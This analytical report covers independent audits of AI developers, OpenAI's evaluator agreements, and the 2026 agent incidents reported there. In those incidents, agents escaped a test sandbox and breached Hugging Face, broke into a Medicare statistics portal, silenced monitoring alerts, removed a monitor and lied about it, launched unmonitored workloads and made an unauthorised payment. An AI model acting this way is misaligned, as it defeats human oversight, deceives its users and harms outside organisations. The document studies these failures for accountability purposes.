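The evaluators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and used AI agents to do much of the reading. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said this analysis used models similar to those in the incident and was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. "It was very credulous," he told reporters, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

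In October 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading each audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three criteria and using the lowest grade as the overall grade. Professional codes, by contrast, treat an auditor as either independent or not.

One of the three criteria is who controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, a second team under the same management gets 1, and a separate organisation that the company pays gets 2. The top grade goes to an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and whom someone other than the company appoints and pays. Another criterion is evidence, graded on the four-step scale of who could have altered the records. The third, substrate independence, concerns whether the auditor's AI tools share a model, software or safeguards with the system under audit.

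The mathematics shows why shared components matter. Suppose the agent misses 20% of the faults of some kind and an AI auditor also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. In general, when each party misses a share *p* of the faults, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, the chance that both miss one is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

This gives 12% with a correlation of 0.5 (three times as much) and 20% with a correlation of 1, in which case the auditor makes no difference.

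Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. A panel of *n* auditors, each pair with correlation *ρ*, is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than two. If a vendor advertises a review by twenty copies of a model, that review provides much less evidence than twenty independent reviews would, especially if the agent under review runs on the same model.

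On these definitions, the Hugging Face investigation could get an overall grade no higher than 1, though it may be the most informative outside investigation of an AI company so far. Control of the auditor would fall between 2 and 3, since METR took no fee but could enter only at OpenAI's invitation. The evidence could get at most grade 1 because OpenAI held the transcripts, and even that grade assumes that the agents could not alter the records. The AI readers' work would score badly on shared components, except where a person rechecked it.

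The grade therefore measures how a finding could have gone wrong, not whether it did. It is also separate from the assurance level, because an auditor can see everything inside a company and still be relying on records the company could have changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a high grade on a badly designed audit gives only "well-attested irrelevance". They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but that figure rests partly on assumed values, and nobody has measured it in real audits.

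### The accord and OpenAI's four evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, the third of which is work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

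The one-page accord does not specify how the reviews should work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard for evaluators called AEF-1, but NPR found that evaluators still lack uniform rules. The terms of each review therefore depend on what the evaluator can negotiate with the company.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, is the fullest public discussion of the terms and quotes OpenAI's announcement at length.

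| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring is under discussion |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
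| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo will assess four written claims, an approach closer to the method of Zhao and colleagues than that of most evaluations. One claim is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single attempt would contradict it. To support it, Apollo would need a complete record of internal use and a rule for what counts as subversion. OpenAI can restrict what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek. Any resulting gap in the record would make a verdict of "supported" harder to justify.

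The evaluators will see more than an AAL-1 auditor normally would, but their questions are too narrow for AAL-2, as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines those levels. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than the one METR proposed and describes the agreements as a first phase.

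Buyers of OpenAI's products will also learn little about ordinary security from the agreements. The evaluators are studying whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would catch the misbehavior. None of the announced tasks covers which files a customer's agent can read or whether its sandbox contains it.

### Who can change the report

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

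The companies are worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who has spent months inside one laboratory may later work inside a rival, and training methods are among the most valuable things either company owns. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from embedding in two laboratories at once. The companies have a stronger case for confidentiality than a software vendor has for hiding whether its sandbox is on by default. But their secrets sometimes overlap with the evidence about risk. One person with experience of past reviews told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions.

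Both companies dispute parts of the story. Anthropic said evaluators it has previously worked with control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms that are new to it. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a type of contract, already in use by AI companies, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

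A company that can correct factual errors may improve a report, but one that can redact may remove the evidence for a finding. A company that can refuse approval may keep a finding out of the report entirely, and readers would probably never learn that it existed. Anthropic's rule for new firms should therefore concern readers most, even if it turns out to be temporary. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

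More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter calling for minimum conditions for evaluators: independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will be less forthcoming with the next evaluator, and at AAL-2, interviews are one of the main ways to check whether practice matches policy.

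The Hugging Face report best shows how company review can change a text. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The evaluators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The evaluators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. They state at the front that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

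OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets, and the evaluators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it was aware the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction. The evaluators stand by their substantive claims. Readers can therefore put more weight on the report's numbers and sequence of events than on its mild language.

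METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the investigation. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on factories for their fees, METR depends on OpenAI to invite it back. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would not remove that pressure, but a legal right of access would.

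Apollo's terms with OpenAI suggest a workable compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI still decides what is confidential, so readers may sometimes get a conclusion without its evidence, but they should at least be able to see where information is missing.

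According to thezvi, Transluce has less freedom because it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine. Brundage and colleagues would adopt a rule that financial auditors use in a related situation. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable inference and say so in the report.

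### Questions for a published audit summary

Summaries of such audits will become more common. According to MINT Lab, Illinois passed a law in July 2026, SB 315, that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from 2028 and to publish summaries. A buyer might therefore read that "an independent evaluator assessed our agent and found no significant issues", which leaves at least seven questions open.

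- What did the evaluator examine? An assessment of the model alone says little about an agent's tools and permissions. A review of the company's procedures may not have involved any testing of the product. The summary should also list what the company kept out of scope.
- Which version, with which settings? The buyer needs to know whether the evaluator tested the agent with the same tools and filters that customers get, and whether anyone checked that the tested version was the one on sale.
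- When did the testing end, and what would make the conclusion lapse? The publication date can be months later. A new tool or a new model is usually reason enough to ask for a fresh test.
- What could the evaluator see? The answer might be the ordinary product, internal records, or the staff as well. If the company selected the records, the buyer should ask how the evaluator knew that they were complete, and whether the company refused any request.
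- Who chose the tests? An evaluator who repeats the company's own tests can confirm the published score but will share the company's blind spots. If the company saw the evaluator's questions beforehand, a good score is worth less. The buyer should also ask whether an AI system did the checking and whether it runs on the same model as the agent.
- Who paid, and in what form? Fees are the obvious case, but free computing credits, a possible acquisition and the hope of being invited back can all matter. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down.
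- Who could change the text? The buyer should ask whether the company could correct errors, redact passages or withhold approval, and whether the evaluator was free to describe what the company removed. The evaluator may be willing to answer this directly. If its contract forbids an answer, the buyer should treat the summary as the company's own document.

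## Incidents and laws that test published statements

An incident can contradict a company's documents even if the company has never given an outside evaluator access. To use an incident as a check, an assessor has to compare what happened with what the developer had published about the safeguard. The published statement may have been false, vague or out of date, or the developer may have published nothing that applied. OpenAI has had the best-documented incidents of 2026, so the fullest comparisons all concern OpenAI.

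### "A highly isolated environment"

When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it wrote that its benchmarks ran "in a highly isolated environment", according to IT Pro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The only opening it described was an internal service that let agents install software packages, and the agents had escaped through it.

OpenAI may have described the design accurately, but the isolation had first failed eight weeks earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 26 August 2026) dates an agent's first unintended internet access to 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how much it mattered. In June, many people at OpenAI could have told an assessor in good faith, but wrongly, that the tests were isolated. OpenAI had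 tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got past it using flaws that nobody knew about.

OpenAI had published much more about safeguards that were not running on these tests. In March it described a monitor that reads the full conversations of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning. IT Brief Australia reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. The description covered coding agents and did not mention evaluations, and a reader who missed that omission could easily have concluded that OpenAI was watching nearly everything its agents did in-house. The July tests were evaluations of hacking ability, and neither the monitors nor the product safeguards were running on them.

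The March figure is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August statement that it had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agent usage before the incident. The two statements may count different things, but a buyer who copied "99.9% monitored" into a risk file should replace it with the weaker wording.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors using what it learned from the same incident, so the estimate may be too favorable. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. If that is right, the breach is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves for customers.

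### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a government inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

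*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated statistics and no patient histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. On 15 September, Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, confirmed that the flaw OpenAI described was real. In this case, an agency outside OpenAI checked at least part of the developer's account on the agency's own servers.

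None of OpenAI's published statements about safeguards appears to have been false in this case. Its July statement was about benchmarks with restricted network access, but this agent's task required it to look things up on the web. The company's product documentation did not cover the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. The government that ran the portal was not an OpenAI customer, so it had no reason to read either document.

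OpenAI's disclosures about incidents were also incomplete at the time. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour that promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It published six new cases the same day, none with significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The Medicare breach became public only when the Australian government announced it on 24 September, at least five weeks after OpenAI learned of it.

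OpenAI had a legitimate reason to wait, because publishing the flaw before the agency had fixed it could have helped attackers. Australian officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. These concerns explain the last two weeks of the delay better than the four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The company attributed those four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 16 September, OpenAI could have told readers that it was holding back a more serious case, without naming the victim.

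### The monitors that agents switched off

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that it now required monitoring for all training and evaluation runs where its stronger models use tools. For its most capable class, Astra, the rule covered every workload with tools. In early October, two agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the monitoring anyway. One silenced the alerts that would have reached staff. The other removed a monitor and denied it when its user asked directly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off.

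OpenAI called this a gap in how it enforces its monitoring requirements. The company required monitoring, but some workloads ran without it. An assessor who reads that a company requires a safeguard should therefore ask what happens to a workload that starts without it. OpenAI plans to terminate such workloads automatically, which implies that it did not always do so before.

Another statement is harder to judge. In a mid-October case report, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had extended monitoring to "all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic". It disclosed the October incidents a few days later. The first agent was building evaluation tasks, and its monitor kept recording, but no person received the alerts. OpenAI did not define whether such traffic counts as monitored, so an auditor using the method of Zhao and colleagues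 could not determine whether "all" was accurate.

OpenAI is more careful in what it tells customers. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, warns that monitoring "can miss issues" and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions. No single failure could contradict that warning, but it does give buyers a reason not to rely on the monitor alone.

If the programmer had copied the agent's false denial into a record of the change, the record would have been wrong even though no person had lied. Companies that let agents write release notes or fill in questionnaires face the same risk.

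### How the facts reached the public

Most of this evidence is self-reported too. Nearly everything outsiders know about the October incidents comes from OpenAI, and the outside report on Hugging Face relied on transcripts OpenAI supplied and a text OpenAI could redact. Developers also decide when to publish. In one case in the table, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

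| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | When the public learned of OpenAI's part | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First internet access on 26 May | Partly in late May; security alert on 19 July | 21 July | 56 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | By 16 October | Up to 112 days |
| Silenced alerts | 3 October | No date published | 20 October | 17 days |

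The shorter delay in October may reflect the new framework, but that incident also had no outside victim whose systems needed repair first. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered on their own roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Because the edit history was on someone else's server, it is better evidence of what the agents posted than any log OpenAI could have produced.

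### Nineteen cases and eighty incidents

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases on its disclosures page, each describing a model doing something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. The threshold is low, because a case need not have harmed anyone or form part of a pattern, and it can come from any stage between development and public release. The cases include serious intrusions, but also a model that answered a question by citing a document it had put on the internet itself.

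The larger number comes from California's lawsuit of 16 November, which alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has described the 80 as "cyber incidents", a stronger phrase than the admission supports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

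The 80 cases cover testing only, while the 19 could come from any stage and may include episodes that OpenAI would not call a loss of control, so subtracting one from the other does not give the number of undisclosed cases. A single published case can also involve many agents. The complaint says about 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack. Still, the state says 80 is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

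Neither number can be used to calculate a failure rate, because many runs gave the agent no tools or no chance to misbehave, and the 80 include only what the reviewers found. Dividing 80 by even one billion runs gives about one in 12 million, which would make a loss of control look almost impossible. Most of the 19 published cases date from May or June, which could reflect how the models of that period behaved or where OpenAI looked hardest.

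### What a clean record is worth

The Australian government's systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, which might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not searched old records. A company that never runs such searches will tend to report fewer incidents than one that does, even if its systems are no more secure.

Suppose a careless developer's agents escape from tests five times a year and a careful developer's escape once, and that the public has an independent 20% chance of hearing about each escape. The careless developer then has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of a year with no public incident, and the careful one has an 80% chance. A clean record is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely for the careful developer. If the careless developer also looks for escapes less and publishes less, so that the public hears of only 5% of them, its chance of a clean record rises to 77%. A clean record would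 then give an assessor almost no evidence about which developer is more careful.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of agents getting into outside systems. Ranking companies by the number of published cases would penalize the one that disclosed the most.

### What a false statement costs under SB 53

Being caught in a false statement embarrasses a company, and it can also be expensive where a law covers the statement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about their compliance, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The framework requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

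The statute bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

There are two exceptions. A company is not liable for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This would probably protect a company that called a sandbox isolated before learning of the flaw. A company may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

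The law covers much less than a security assessor would want. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A vendor that falsely wrote "the agent cannot send files outside the company" would normally face contract or consumer law instead. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) after the wiki episode that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will see only anonymised annual summaries.

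In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that the company's framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had treated the model as high risk, but said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act alone over long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow documents they write themselves, because a vague framework is easier to comply with.

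### California's complaint against OpenAI

The November suit relies on older law. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts describe no separate claim under SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can prove that a practice was fraudulent by showing that it was likely to deceive the public, without proving intent.

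*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the allegation by Bonta's office that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This is the state's summary of OpenAI's assurances, so the strength of the allegation depends on OpenAI's original words, when it published them and which systems they described. OpenAI's 21 July description of a "highly isolated environment" could not have deceived anyone before the attack. A general promise of oversight from the spring would be more damaging, because OpenAI has since admitted that its monitors did not run on the tests in question.

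In the complaint, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He also blames its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" for outsiders not knowing the full extent of the problem. An attorney general can demand documents that an index maker cannot, but the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If so, the state's investigators were still working largely from the company's own descriptions.

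OpenAI says the suit seems to single it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited the technical report, the separate outside report, the notices to affected organisations and the stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. This response addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of deception, because publishing an accurate report in August does not make an earlier statement true. No court has ruled on either claim, so an assessor should treat the complaint as a list of allegations, some of which rest on OpenAI's admissions.

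The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. One defendant would have to be penalized for 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53, so how the court counts violations could matter more than the amount per violation. The order and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI far more than either penalty.

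Much of the complaint draws on what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Other developers may decide it is safer to publish less, as economists would predict when disclosure has worse consequences for the company. A law requiring every large developer to report the same kinds of incident would weaken that incentive, because staying silent would be illegal. The White House accord on AI safety is nonbinding, so it does not have this effect.

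### What the European Union asks for, and who sees it

The EU's AI Act requires more detailed documents than SB 53 does, but most of them go to officials. Makers of high-risk systems must document each system's architecture, development, testing and cybersecurity measures, keep the documentation for ten years and give it on request to national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. A company that gives the authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

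Outsiders will be able to see part of this in a public EU database. For most listed high-risk uses, an entry should include the system's purpose, a short description of how it works and its instructions for use. The instructions must state the level of cybersecurity the maker tested, which is more than many vendors publish now. Entries for policing and migration systems will not be public.

None of this helps a buyer yet. Zhao and colleagues note that the logging and human-oversight duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The documentation duties follow the same timetable. An ordinary office agent that summarises files and sends email may never count as high-risk.

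Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Developers that sign it fill in a standard documentation form for each model. They give some of the answers to companies that build on the model and the rest to the authorities only on request. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of it. Developers of the most powerful models also send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, which should cover their security measures. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

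The public is sure to get a summary of the content used to train each model, which is useful to authors and publishers but contains very little that would help a security team. An official who reads the full file can ask for more information and fine a company that misleads, so the file may well be more accurate than a system card. But outsiders cannot tell whether any official has read it. A firm that builds an email agent on someone else's model is entitled to documentation about that model, but its customers are not and would have to ask the firm for it.
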